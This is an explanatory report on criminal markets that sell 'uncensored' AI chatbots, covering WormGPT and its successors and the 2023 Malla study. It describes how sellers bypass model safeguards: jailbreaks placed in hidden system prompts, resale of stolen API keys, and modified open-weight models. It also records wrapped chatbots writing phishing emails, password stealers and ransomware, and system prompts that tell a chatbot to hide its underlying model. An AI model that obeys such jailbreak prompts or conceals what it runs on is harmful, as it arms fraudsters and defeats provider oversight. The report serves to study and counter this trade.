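# Third-party wrappers that remove AI model safeguards, and the markets that sell them

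## How a wrapper changes what a model will do

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text in reply to whatever it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are chat services built on such models. The companies that make them add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as writing computer viruses or fraudulent emails. Since 2023, a trade has grown in which sellers take a model made by someone else, remove or override its safeguards, and offer the result as "uncensored", sometimes explicitly to criminals and sometimes to the general public.

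A wrapper is software or instructions placed between a model and its users that change how the model behaves or how it is sold. Most wrappers are harmless. A shop's customer-service assistant, for example, is often a wrapper around a large AI company's model. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe*, illicit wrappers followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when hackers built software that rephrased forbidden requests in language that tricked the model into answering, so users no longer had to know how to do this themselves.

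### One request, from the user to the answer

When a paying customer requests a phishing email, a message that impersonates a bank or an employer to obtain a password, the request first reaches the seller's computers. There the seller can record it, reword it, choose a model to answer it and deduct a fee.

The seller's program then sends the request through an API, the interface that connects a developer's software to a hosted model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it through an account. The provider uses an API key, in effect a long password for programs, to identify which account to bill. The seller puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see, before the user's words. Honest developers use it to set a tone or a subject, but a dishonest one can fill it with a jailbreak, which is text written to make a model ignore its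 training to refuse. The seller's program then sends the jailbreak automatically with every buyer's request.

From this point, the upstream provider controls the request. This is the company that made the model or the one that runs it for paying developers, which can be different companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud and tells customers there that OpenAI has no access to their prompts or the answers, so monitoring is left to Microsoft. The provider checks the key and the account's limits, scans the request for harmful content, and lets the model generate a reply.

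How the model treats the seller's instructions depends on its training. OpenAI trains its models to follow the platform first, then the developer, then the user, an order set out in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Developers can change a great deal within that order. A user who asks for a mocking "roast" will generally get one, although the default is against abuse. Neither developers nor users can change a smaller set of hard rules, described in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A seller whose wrapper changes a default is using the product as intended, while a seller who uses a jailbreak is trying to make their text override the hard rules.

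The provider also scans the reply and can block it. A reply that passes goes back to the seller, who can put any brand name on it before the buyer reads it.

### The layers, and what each wrapper touches

Refusal training trains a model to decline certain requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes it as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, which is why the makers of the most advanced models now add external filters as standard. These are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's filters, described in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), are specialised versions of its model, Claude, and several can monitor one conversation for different harms. When a filter flags a possible attempt to obtain malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow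 set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

Account monitoring works more slowly and looks for patterns across many requests. At Microsoft, algorithms flag signs of recurring abuse, AI models review a sample of the customer's traffic, and employees look at it where necessary. Microsoft may then slow or suspend the customer's service. Such monitoring depends on records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that the large providers offer, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its logs for 90 days in its standard tier. Some approved OpenAI customers can have their content left out of the logs. The usage rules that customers accept do not block anything by themselves, but they entitle a provider to act. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, for example, a customer who circumvents safeguards can lose access.

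A jailbreak targets the model's refusal training but leaves the external filters running, though a seller may also look for wording that the filters miss. Resale makes account monitoring harder because requests from many people arrive through one customer's account. Providers can partly address this by having developers send a label for the end user with each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these labels but does not require them, and a seller of forbidden answers has little reason to supply honest ones.

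A reseller that hides its buyers by leaving out user labels risks an interruption for everyone it serves through the same account. When traffic to certain models looks like suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation if it sends no user labels, but only the user concerned if it does.

### Four kinds of supply

The mildest kind of wrapper consists of custom instructions inside a provider's own platform. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with a builder's own instructions, files and tools, shared through OpenAI's store, and some builders have used that store for GPTs that break its rules. OpenAI keeps control of the model and the traffic, and builders cannot read people's conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* describes automatic policy checks before publication. OpenAI no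 longer lets personal accounts create new GPTs and plans to retire most existing ones on 11 December 2026. Their successors, plugins, also bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps.

Other sellers pay for API access like any developer, add a jailbreak and resell the answers. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, traced one such storefront, Kriminal, to xAI's model Grok. These sellers own very little, because ordinary companies supply the model, the web hosting and the payment system. Each company sees only its own part, so the payment processor sees that a payment was made but not what it was for.

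People who use stolen API access avoid the bill, and their traffic appears under someone else's name. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses a network of using exposed credentials to take over customers' accounts, altering what the services would do and reselling them. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of still-valid session tokens for technology and AI services, along with dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a person logged in, so a thief who copies it needs no password. One victim, a software architect, received a bill for $25,000. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

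Many sellers in that market offer model access at discounts of 70 to 90 per cent and have no particular interest in safeguards. Some open fake accounts to collect free trial credit rather than stealing from other customers. One service of this type had nearly 900 active users when a configuration error exposed its records. A buyer there gets the normal model, including its refusals, unless somebody adds a jailbreak.

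In the last kind of wrapper, the seller runs a modified model on owned or rented computers instead of using a provider's service, and charges for access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A modified model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses, which is what sellers usually mean by an "uncensored" model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted thousands of them on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models.

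| Kind of supply | What it removes | What remains | Who can see the use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions on the provider's platform | Some refusals, if the instructions work as a jailbreak | External filters, account monitoring, usage rules | The provider; the builder cannot read users' conversations | The provider; the builder |
| Paid API access, resold with a jailbreak | Some refusals, while the jailbreak works; the provider's view of individual buyers | External filters, monitoring of the seller's account, usage rules | The seller sees each buyer; the provider sees one customer's traffic | The provider, by closing the account; the seller; the web host, for the storefront |
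| Stolen API access | The link between the account holder and the real user; some refusals, if the seller adds a jailbreak | External filters as set for the victim's account, monitoring, spending caps | The provider; the victim, through bills and usage records; the reseller, if requests pass through its computers | The victim or the provider, by cancelling the key or session; a court, for the sales website |
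| Modified open-weight model, run by the seller | Refusal training; the developer's filters and account monitoring do not apply | Licence terms, the law, and any filter the seller chooses to add | The seller | The seller; the seller's web host; the developer has no switch |

Real services mix these kinds. A storefront can send one question to a rented model and the next to a modified one, and the buyer may be unable to tell which model answered.

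### Why a jailbreak expires and altered weights do not

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into a reply. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in how the model handles a certain kind of text, without changing the parameters. It has to succeed again with every request, on computers that the provider controls. Once the provider knows of the weakness, it can retrain the model, train a filter to recognise the text, or close the accounts that send it. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and keeps a range of rapid responses ready.

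When a jailbreak stops working, the seller can write another. ThreatDown notes that even the largest AI companies suspect perfect resistance is not currently possible. Subscribers to a jailbreak service are therefore paying partly for replacements, and the value of the subscription depends on the seller's willingness to keep writing them.

When a model's weights are open, producers change the weights themselves. Some suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal, while others train the model further on examples in which it complies. Anyone who saves the altered file keeps the change, and the developer can't correct it later because the file has no link back to them. Deleting the original does little once redistributors, who repackage other people's models into smaller or more convenient files, have made copies. 10a Labs found such copies under separate accounts and on separate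 sites after the originals were gone.

The alteration that uncensors a model is permanent in that copy, but it is not always complete, and its quality varies. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by B. A. Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so about a quarter of requests still did not produce what the user wanted.

The effect also depends on where the altered model runs. Several providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which can also make it refuse less. But as Ansari points out, controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. Microsoft, for instance, tests a customer's fine-tuned model for harmful responses and records whether it is fit to deploy. Altering the weights defeats refusal training, but the filters and account monitoring stop applying only when the model also leaves the provider's computers.

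### Where the sellers find their buyers

Sellers often advertise in one place and deliver in another. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found that sellers in 2023 usually set up a website or a page on a chatbot platform, promoted it on underground forums and dark-web marketplaces, and sent interested readers to a storefront to pay. Chatbot platforms, such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, work like app stores. Some sellers used Poe to display free samples.

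Sellers can use Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels, for both advertising and customer service. The developer of Xanthorox, a chatbot marketed for cybercrime, ran a Telegram channel with more than 600 followers, sold access through the chat service Discord for cryptocurrency, and later opened a polished online shop. Scientific American reported at least 13 subscriptions sold, at $200 a month and then $300. That is a small business, much smaller than the alarm in security companies' blogs would suggest.

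Model repositories are more like suppliers than shops, since their files are usually free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face and found 11,598 uncensored ones. The site had marked about one in six of these as not suitable for all audiences. Some sellers run ordinary websites that any search engine will find. Kirk observes that many sites selling discounted access look professional enough that buyers may not realise they are breaking the AI company's terms.

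### Criminal offers and lawful services with few restrictions

Having fewer safeguards does not make a service criminal. Anthropic lets some users work without certain filters after manually checking who they are and how they protect their information. Venice.ai sells access to mainstream models and openly offers modified ones at published prices. A novelist or a security tester may have good reasons to want a model that refuses less.

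How a seller got the model and what they advertise it for are more informative than the label "uncensored". Using a stolen key is a crime in most countries, reselling paid access against the provider's terms is primarily a breach of contract, and running a modified model may be neither if its licence allows it. A chatbot advertised for fraud also differs from a general one that will discuss fraud among other topics.

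10a Labs used a language model to sort 1,643 publicly posted applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The rest could be put to lawful or harmful use. The 25 per cent figure is rough because nobody checked the model's judgements against a human reader's.

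## WormGPT, from one product to a name many sellers use

WormGPT was one of the first chatbots marketed specifically to criminals. A user called Last announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language site with a busy trade in cybercrime tools, and put it on sale there on 28 June. Sales lasted about six weeks. Other sellers have used the name ever since for services that run on different models and have no proven link to Last.

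### The original, June to August 2023

Last told buyers that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Last also claimed that the team had trained the model further on material about malware, but kept the data secret, so outsiders could not judge how much the extra training added. GPT-J may have had no refusal training for the team to remove. In a farewell letter reproduced in Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, Last described GPT-J as uncensored and said anyone could get similar results from it.

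WormGPT was still unusual for its time. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, judged it most likely the only real custom language model mentioned on Hack Forums. More than a year later, Baron and Wojtyla (2024), in *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, considered it the only one built for crime. "Custom" here means that the sellers had apparently trained an existing model further rather than building one from scratch.

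Sources disagree about the price, partly because there was more than one price list. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, gives €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year and about €5,000 for a private installation. LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* gives the same figures and adds that Last sold a second, supposedly better version only by the year. Sancho and Ciancaglini report a flat €100 a month. Krebs on Security (2023) puts licences at €500 to €5,000 and mentions no monthly rate. Outpost24 also found a price list from a second seller, darkstux, who charged $90 a month or $850 a year.

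Outpost24 thinks darkstux was probably the project's developer and may have bought it from Last in mid-July. But on 21 July, Last told customers that the project had no website and that anyone selling it outside two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. So even while the original was on sale, buyers had trouble telling who owned WormGPT.

WormGPT became famous through one email. In July the security company SlashNext asked it to write an email pressuring an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. SlashNext's account, now published as Varonis' *WormGPT*, called the result persuasive and cunning. This was a single test, and SlashNext sells protection against such emails. LevelBlue then tried the same email task on ChatGPT, along with a malware example from the seller's advertising. ChatGPT refused the direct request for the email but wrote something close to it after some rewording.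 It also wrote a script to the same requirements as the malware when LevelBlue presented the request as legitimate. LevelBlue had no access to WormGPT and could compare ChatGPT's output only with published examples, but it saw little difference. More than 100 news sites nonetheless covered WormGPT, by Baron and Wojtyla's count.

On 8 August, Krebs on Security identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who agreed to an interview. Morais said that about 200 customers had paid and that other coders had done roughly two-thirds of the work. He also said the service now blocked several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, because he wanted people to see it as uncensored rather than criminal. But in late July, Last was still telling forum users that the service would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

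Last stopped selling WormGPT the day the article appeared, or the next day according to Outpost24, and blamed the publicity. The Telegram channels of Last and darkstux both closed, and some customers who had bought yearly or lifetime access lost it.

### Two later versions, on Mixtral and on Grok

The day after the closure, a seller on BreachForums, another hacking forum, offered a $10 alternative called Evil-GPT. A forum user who tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, which suggests it was a wrapper around OpenAI's models. Baron and Wojtyla report that several other successors refused illegal requests the way ChatGPT does, revealing that they were wrappers too. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) reports that by 2024 sellers were listing a "WormGPT 3.0" in the unverified sections of major forums, with much the same promises as in 2023.

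Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two later services in detail. A user called xzin0vich advertised one on BreachForums on 26 October 2024. Buyers used it through a Telegram chatbot and paid either once or by subscription, and its channel had about 7,500 members. A user called keanu advertised the other, which also used a Telegram chatbot, on the same forum on 25 February 2025. Two news reports on the study, The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* and CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, give prices of up to €5,000 for these newer services, but Simonovich gives those prices for the original 2023 WormGPT.

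Simonovich got access to both chatbots and asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer, and both complied. Simonovich then used jailbreaks on the chatbots to make them reveal what they ran on.

The keanu chatbot named Grok, xAI's hosted model, in its answers, and Simonovich later extracted the chatbot's system prompt. A few days later, the prompt had changed to include instructions against revealing it. Simonovich also extracted a system prompt from the xzin0vich chatbot, with an instruction not to answer as the "standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral, such as how many specialised sub-networks process each piece of text.

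This evidence is good but not conclusive. A language model cannot inspect its own architecture, so when it names itself it relies on its training data or the text it is given, and either can be wrong. The technical details of Mixtral are public, so a different model could have learned them. The leaked prompt is stronger evidence, because the seller wrote it for the model rather than for customers, but it could be left over from an earlier version of the service. Simonovich considered that possibility before concluding with "high confidence" that the model was Mixtral.

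Simonovich gave no such rating for Grok. The evidence there is mainly the chatbot's own answers, and the report first says that the service "appears to be" a wrapper around Grok, then states it as fact. xAI could have checked by searching its traffic for the extracted prompt, but neither xAI nor Mistral replied to questions from The Record or CyberScoop. ThreatDown later traced Kriminal to Grok, which makes the claim more plausible because it shows another seller using the same arrangement.

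It is also unclear what xzin0vich did to Mixtral or where the model ran. Simonovich thought the seller had probably trained it further on criminal material. SOCRadar, in a later summary of the same study, described both services as running through ordinary APIs with no new training. Neither account includes enough evidence to settle the question.

### WormGPT 4 and its free rival

In late 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a service that its sellers called WormGPT on their website and WormGPT 4 on Telegram. The sellers had begun a sales campaign around 27 September. Access cost $50 for a month, $110 for three months, $175 for a year or $220 for life, and buyers could also get the full source code. If the product was a wrapper, that code may have been only the wrapper. The Telegram channel had 571 subscribers.

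Unit 42 asked the service for a script that would lock every PDF file on a Windows computer. It produced one with strong encryption, adjustable settings and an optional part for sending stolen files out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It also wrote a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled. Unit 42 calls the script "functional" in one place and "rudimentary" in another, and does not report testing it on a computer with security software. The test therefore showed that the service would answer, but gave much less evidence about whether an attack would succeed.

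KawaiiGPT's makers published it for free on a public code-sharing site. Unit 42 first identified it in July 2025, and its researchers could usually set it up in under five minutes. They used it to generate a phishing email in the name of a fake bank, a ransom note, a script that runs commands on another Linux computer, and a script that finds stored emails and sends them to an attacker. The Linux script logs in as a legitimate user, so an attacker would already need that user's login details. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week, while its Telegram channel had 180 members in early November.

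Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT purpose-built malicious models, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The sellers of WormGPT 4 would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own model. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed to have a custom model, but also mentioned running expenses and work involving "Grok / Claude" in a weekly update. This suggests that KawaiiGPT may use rented models, but doesn't show which model answered Unit 42's requests.

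### The name in 2026

SOCRadar, another security company, bought access in 2026 through one of the ordinary public websites now using the WormGPT name. Its researchers paid in cryptocurrency and had a working Telegram bot within about an hour, after some help from a human operator with poor English. SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best". The bot wrote a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, but anyone could easily find the same script online. It also wrote a version for Apple computers and a working imitation of Google's sign-in page that collected passwords, but its ransomware hardly worked.

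In February 2026 someone posted what they claimed was the customer database of one such website, with the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 users. The operators have not confirmed the leak, but the news site Cybernews judged that the sample looked consistent with real records (Zimmermann, *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*). If the database is genuine, the site had nearly a hundred times as many registered users as the original WormGPT had paying customers by August 2023 (about 200), although the number of records does not show how many of the site's users paid.

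The site's history is also unclear. Outpost24 saw a website at the same address promoting WormGPT for darkstux in July 2023. But SOCRadar found no verifiable connection between the current site and the original developer, and web addresses can change owners.

By June 2026, the security company Rapid7 was treating the name WormGPT as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. In *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), it reports that the modern versions share no code with the original and are often simple wrappers around commercial models. Rapid7 does not explain how it compared the code, but the tests by Cato Networks and SOCRadar give no reason to doubt these claims.

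### What sellers gain by not training a model

Last's team also started from someone else's model, so the main step later sellers could skip was training. Sancho and Ciancaglini estimate that customising even one model would take a dedicated team months, on top of the cost of computing. Last claimed to have worked on WormGPT since February 2023, four months before the launch. One person with modest programming skills could set up a service that resells Grok's answers, which requires an API account, a jailbreak in the system prompt, a Telegram bot and a way to take payments.

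The seller's costs also change, because training costs money before the first sale, whereas API charges rise with every question buyers ask. A seller offering unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee can lose money on heavy users. In return, the seller gets a far stronger model than GPT-J and a provider that keeps improving it. Someone who downloads Mixtral avoids the provider's charges but has to own or rent computers powerful enough to run it, and keep them working.

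Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the sellers' system prompts and cancel their API keys, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game". How quickly keanu's prompt changed suggests he was right. Mistral cannot cut off a seller who runs a copy of Mixtral on their own machine. But xzin0vich and keanu both relied on Telegram to reach customers and deliver answers, so Telegram could have interrupted both services whatever model they used.

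Low entry costs help buyers more than sellers. A year of WormGPT cost €550 in 2023, and a year of WormGPT 4 cost $175 in 2025. These were different products from different people, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect prices to fall when almost anyone can offer a substitute. A familiar name then becomes one of the few advantages a seller can have, but nobody can enforce ownership of the WormGPT name, as Last had already discovered in July 2023.

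### What the closure achieved

Closing WormGPT ended one team's public sales, but the same capabilities remained available. People could still download GPT-J and, as stated in the farewell letter, get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Outpost24 saw a forum user offer to buy the project moments after Last announced its end.

The closure may still have made it harder for buyers to find a working tool for a while. If Sancho and Ciancaglini were right, it removed the only custom model on Hack Forums, and many of the replacements were scams or wrappers that still refused requests. Researchers at the security company Sophos found many forum users sceptical of AI tools in general. But the closure's effect is hard to isolate, because resellers and imitators had appeared in July, before the closure.

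Publicity made WormGPT a name worth copying, but it also seems to have led to the original's shutdown. Rapid7 also mentions pressure from law enforcement, but the accounts from August 2023 describe only media attention. Krebs could put media pressure on Last because Last's old usernames led to an Instagram account under a real name. Simonovich, Unit 42 and SOCRadar identify the later sellers only by pseudonym, if at all.

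## The underground market of 2023, measured in 212 services

WormGPT drew most of the press coverage in 2023, but it was one of at least 14 paid services that sellers were advertising to criminals by that autumn. Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Indiana University Bloomington, made the first systematic study of this market and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. They call such a service a "Malla", short for malicious LLM (large language model) application. They counted 212 Mallas, including the 14 paid services and 198 free chatbots on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT.

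### How the researchers found them

Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, including Hack Forums and BreachForums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords related to language models, used GPT-4 to filter the results, and then checked the text and images by hand. They found 25 listings, about one in 530, that offered a malicious service built on a language model. Eleven sellers posted these listings, and one seller posted 11 of the 25.

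The first listing, for a product called CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023. In July and August, when WormGPT was in the news, the number of listings rose from two to 12, but the market was still tiny. The count is a minimum, because a keyword search on nine sites misses anyone who sold only through private chats or under an unexpected name.

The free chatbots came from Poe, owned by Quora, and FlowGPT, which both let users add their own instructions to an existing model and share the result. According to FlowGPT's *Getting Started*, a prompt shared there joins a library where other users can find it. The researchers searched by keyword and found 575 chatbots on Poe and 174 on FlowGPT. A program designed to spot text unsuitable for the workplace flagged 571 of these as suspicious. The researchers then asked the flagged chatbots for malicious code, phishing emails and fraudulent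 web pages, making each request three times. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable, and 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT met that test.

One usable answer in three is a low standard. Lin and colleagues give no scores for the same models without the added instructions, so it is hard to tell how much those instructions contributed. On FlowGPT's public counters, the malicious chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots of other kinds. But the counters don't show what people asked, and a jailbreak that produces phishing emails will also produce plenty of answers that are merely rude or sexual.

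### What the services ran on

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, seven by buying them and two as free samples from the sellers. To find out which model each service used, they read the source code or the service's Poe page for some, and for others watched the data passing between the service's website and their own computer. The evidence was less conclusive for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, so they trained a classifier to recognise six candidate models from their answers. It scored 0.87 on both precision and recall, meaning about 87 per cent of its attributions to a model were right and it caught about 87 per cent of each model's answers. It would have misidentified a service that used any model outside those six. For all three services, its result matched what the seller claimed or what the traffic suggested.

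Six of the nine ran on hosted models from OpenAI. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT used GPT-3.5, and the researchers found jailbreaks in the last two. Their summary list puts EscapeGPT among the services with uncensored models, but the evidence better supports GPT-3.5, because EscapeGPT's traffic contained that model's name and a jailbreak setting.

Evil-GPT and DarkGPT used an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, and WolfGPT used Davinci-002. Lin and colleagues call these models uncensored because they would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. The code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT added no instructions, so buyers were paying for little more than a connection to OpenAI.

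Only FreedomGPT ran on a modified model, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The other two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreaks, and the researchers do not name a model for either.

The free chatbots relied even more heavily on hosted models. Of the chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 16 on Anthropic's Claude models, and six on GPT-4. The remaining two used Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama model further trained on sexual material and popular for role-play. Across paid and free services, 202 of the 205 with an identified model used hosted ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.

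Most of what the sellers added was text, and much of it resembled text that was already public. Lin and colleagues collected 182 jailbreaks from the paid and free services, including hidden ones that they got the chatbots to reveal. They also collected 744 published jailbreaks and found 96 that still made GPT-3.5 write malicious code. On average, programs from the paid services were more like the programs written using these public jailbreaks than like each other. One paid program was identical to one of these except for the comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers.

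Prices ran from 10 forum tokens for CodeGPT or MakerGPT to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT. Most sellers preferred subscriptions, typically $65 to $120 a month. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with the $399 another seller charged for a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and conclude that the AI services were a cheaper source of malicious code. That comparison favours the AI services too much, because subscribers get code that may not run rather than a finished program like the worm.

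### How well they worked

To measure quality, the researchers took 31 requests from the sellers' advertisements and put each one to every service three times. Twenty-one were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages. An answer first had to contain the right kind of material, such as code, rather than a refusal or a lecture. Code then had to compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program without errors. A web page had to pass an error check and open in ordinary browsers. An email had to score 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs.

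The last measure was evasion, the share of all answers that both passed the earlier checks and escaped a detector. For code and web pages, the detector was VirusTotal, which checks a file with many antivirus programs at once. For emails, it was OOPSpam, a commercial spam filter.

| Service | Price | Model | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Readable emails that also evaded the spam filter | Working phishing pages | Status in March 2024 |
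|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% | Website closed |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 13% | 33% | Ended with its model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% | Ended with its model |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% | Ended with its model |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; jailbreak | 29% | 27% | 0% | 13% | Available |
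| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 0% | 13% | Website closed |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% | 13% | 0% | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; jailbreak | 11% | 0% | 0% | 13% | Available |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% | Available |

Each percentage is a share of a service's answers to one type of request. The percentages for emails and web pages are based on only about 15 answers per service, so 13 per cent means two successes.

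EscapeGPT was the best at code and web pages, and XXXGPT was the worst at code. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, yet 86 per cent of its answers to code requests contained no code. Lin and colleagues point out that price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did much worse than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time fee of $10.

The underlying model explains more of the differences. The three services built on the older Davinci models produced code that compiled in 52 to 65 per cent of answers. The three built on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, ranged from 5 to 67 per cent. The wider range is consistent with the idea that a service built on a model that refuses depends on how well its jailbreak works, though six services are too few to prove it.

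On average, the free chatbots produced code that compiled 26 per cent of the time on Poe and 30 per cent on FlowGPT, near the middle of the range for paid services. When asked for a phishing page, the Poe chatbots still declined on ethical grounds 55 per cent of the time, and the FlowGPT chatbots 48 per cent.

WolfGPT's emails did well against the spam filter because they were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other paid services, so they contained fewer of the words the filter checks for.

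Code evaded detection much more often than email did. VirusTotal missed every program from EscapeGPT that compiled and all but one from DarkGPT. Two security professionals examined 30 such programs and 30 phishing pages that had escaped detection, and judged 26 of the programs and 27 of the pages malicious. Being new probably helped the programs evade detection, since antivirus software is best at recognising files that somebody has already reported.

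Even programs that compiled often failed to work. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre software package, and tested the results on the vulnerable version. Of the 50 programs the services produced, 22 compiled and none succeeded. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of the 39 programs tested on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application used for training, did break in. The services could therefore reproduce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a particular target.

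The phishing material did no better with human readers. In an online survey of 83 American adults, participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. For web pages the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. Participants were generally suspicious, and mistook nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing. The researchers also removed sender addresses and web addresses, which people often rely on in real life, but they did so for every example, so the comparison with older phishing is fair.

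Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used material like this. None of the code they had generated appeared in VirusTotal's records of earlier reports, and none of it closely matched a sample of 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages. This is weak evidence that nobody used the services, because a model writes something different each time and 71 emails is a very small sample. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the services are generally not very effective, but that a criminal market may not need a high success rate. This is true of phishing, where a sender can contact thousands of people and needs only a few to respond.

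### The money, and the goods that never arrived

The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT through websites that promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment cleared, but they received nothing from any of the three. Their seven other known purchases succeeded. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked about its capabilities and refused to deal with them. Forum users had separately reported WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and a related product, DarkBARD, as scams. The quality tests therefore leave out some of the best-known services of 2023, and several of those services may have had no working product.

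Lin and colleagues also traced payments to two addresses used to sell WormGPT, one for Bitcoin and one for the cryptocurrency ether. From 20 July to 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments and the ether address 57. The researchers value these at $26,783 and $1,542, a total of $28,325. That averages $515 a day over 55 days, which gives their figure of about $15,965 for a 31-day month.

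This calculation seems wrong. Given the number of payments, these values imply an average of $992 per Bitcoin payment and $27 per ether payment, but $27 would not have bought even the cheapest month WormGPT advertised, which cost about €60.

The error appears to be in the conversion to dollars. According to the researchers, the addresses received 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. One bitcoin cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer, so the bitcoin received was worth about $6,000 to $7,200. One ether cost roughly $1,550 to $1,900, so the ether was worth about $3,700 to $4,600. The published values of $26,783 and $1,542 are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in mid-October 2023, when the data collection ended. The researchers may have added the two prices without multiplying them by the amounts received.

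With that correction, the two addresses took in about $10,000 to $12,000, or $5,500 to $6,700 a month. That is still good money for one person, but well under half of what the study reports. The average payment becomes about $220 to $270 in bitcoin and $65 to $80 in ether, which fits a mix of monthly and longer subscriptions much better.

It is also uncertain who received the money. Payments continued until mid-September, but WormGPT's original seller had stopped selling about five weeks earlier and had denied having a website. Some of the 84 payments may therefore have come from people who, like the researchers, bought from a WormGPT website and got nothing.

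### What ended the services, and what did not

Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as to FlowGPT in October 2023 and Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots, but FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 38 of the 125 chatbots on Poe (30 per cent) and 10 of the 73 on FlowGPT (14 per cent) were no longer available. The difference is consistent with Poe having acted on the report, but the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports caused any of the removals, and chatbots also disappear when their owners lose interest.

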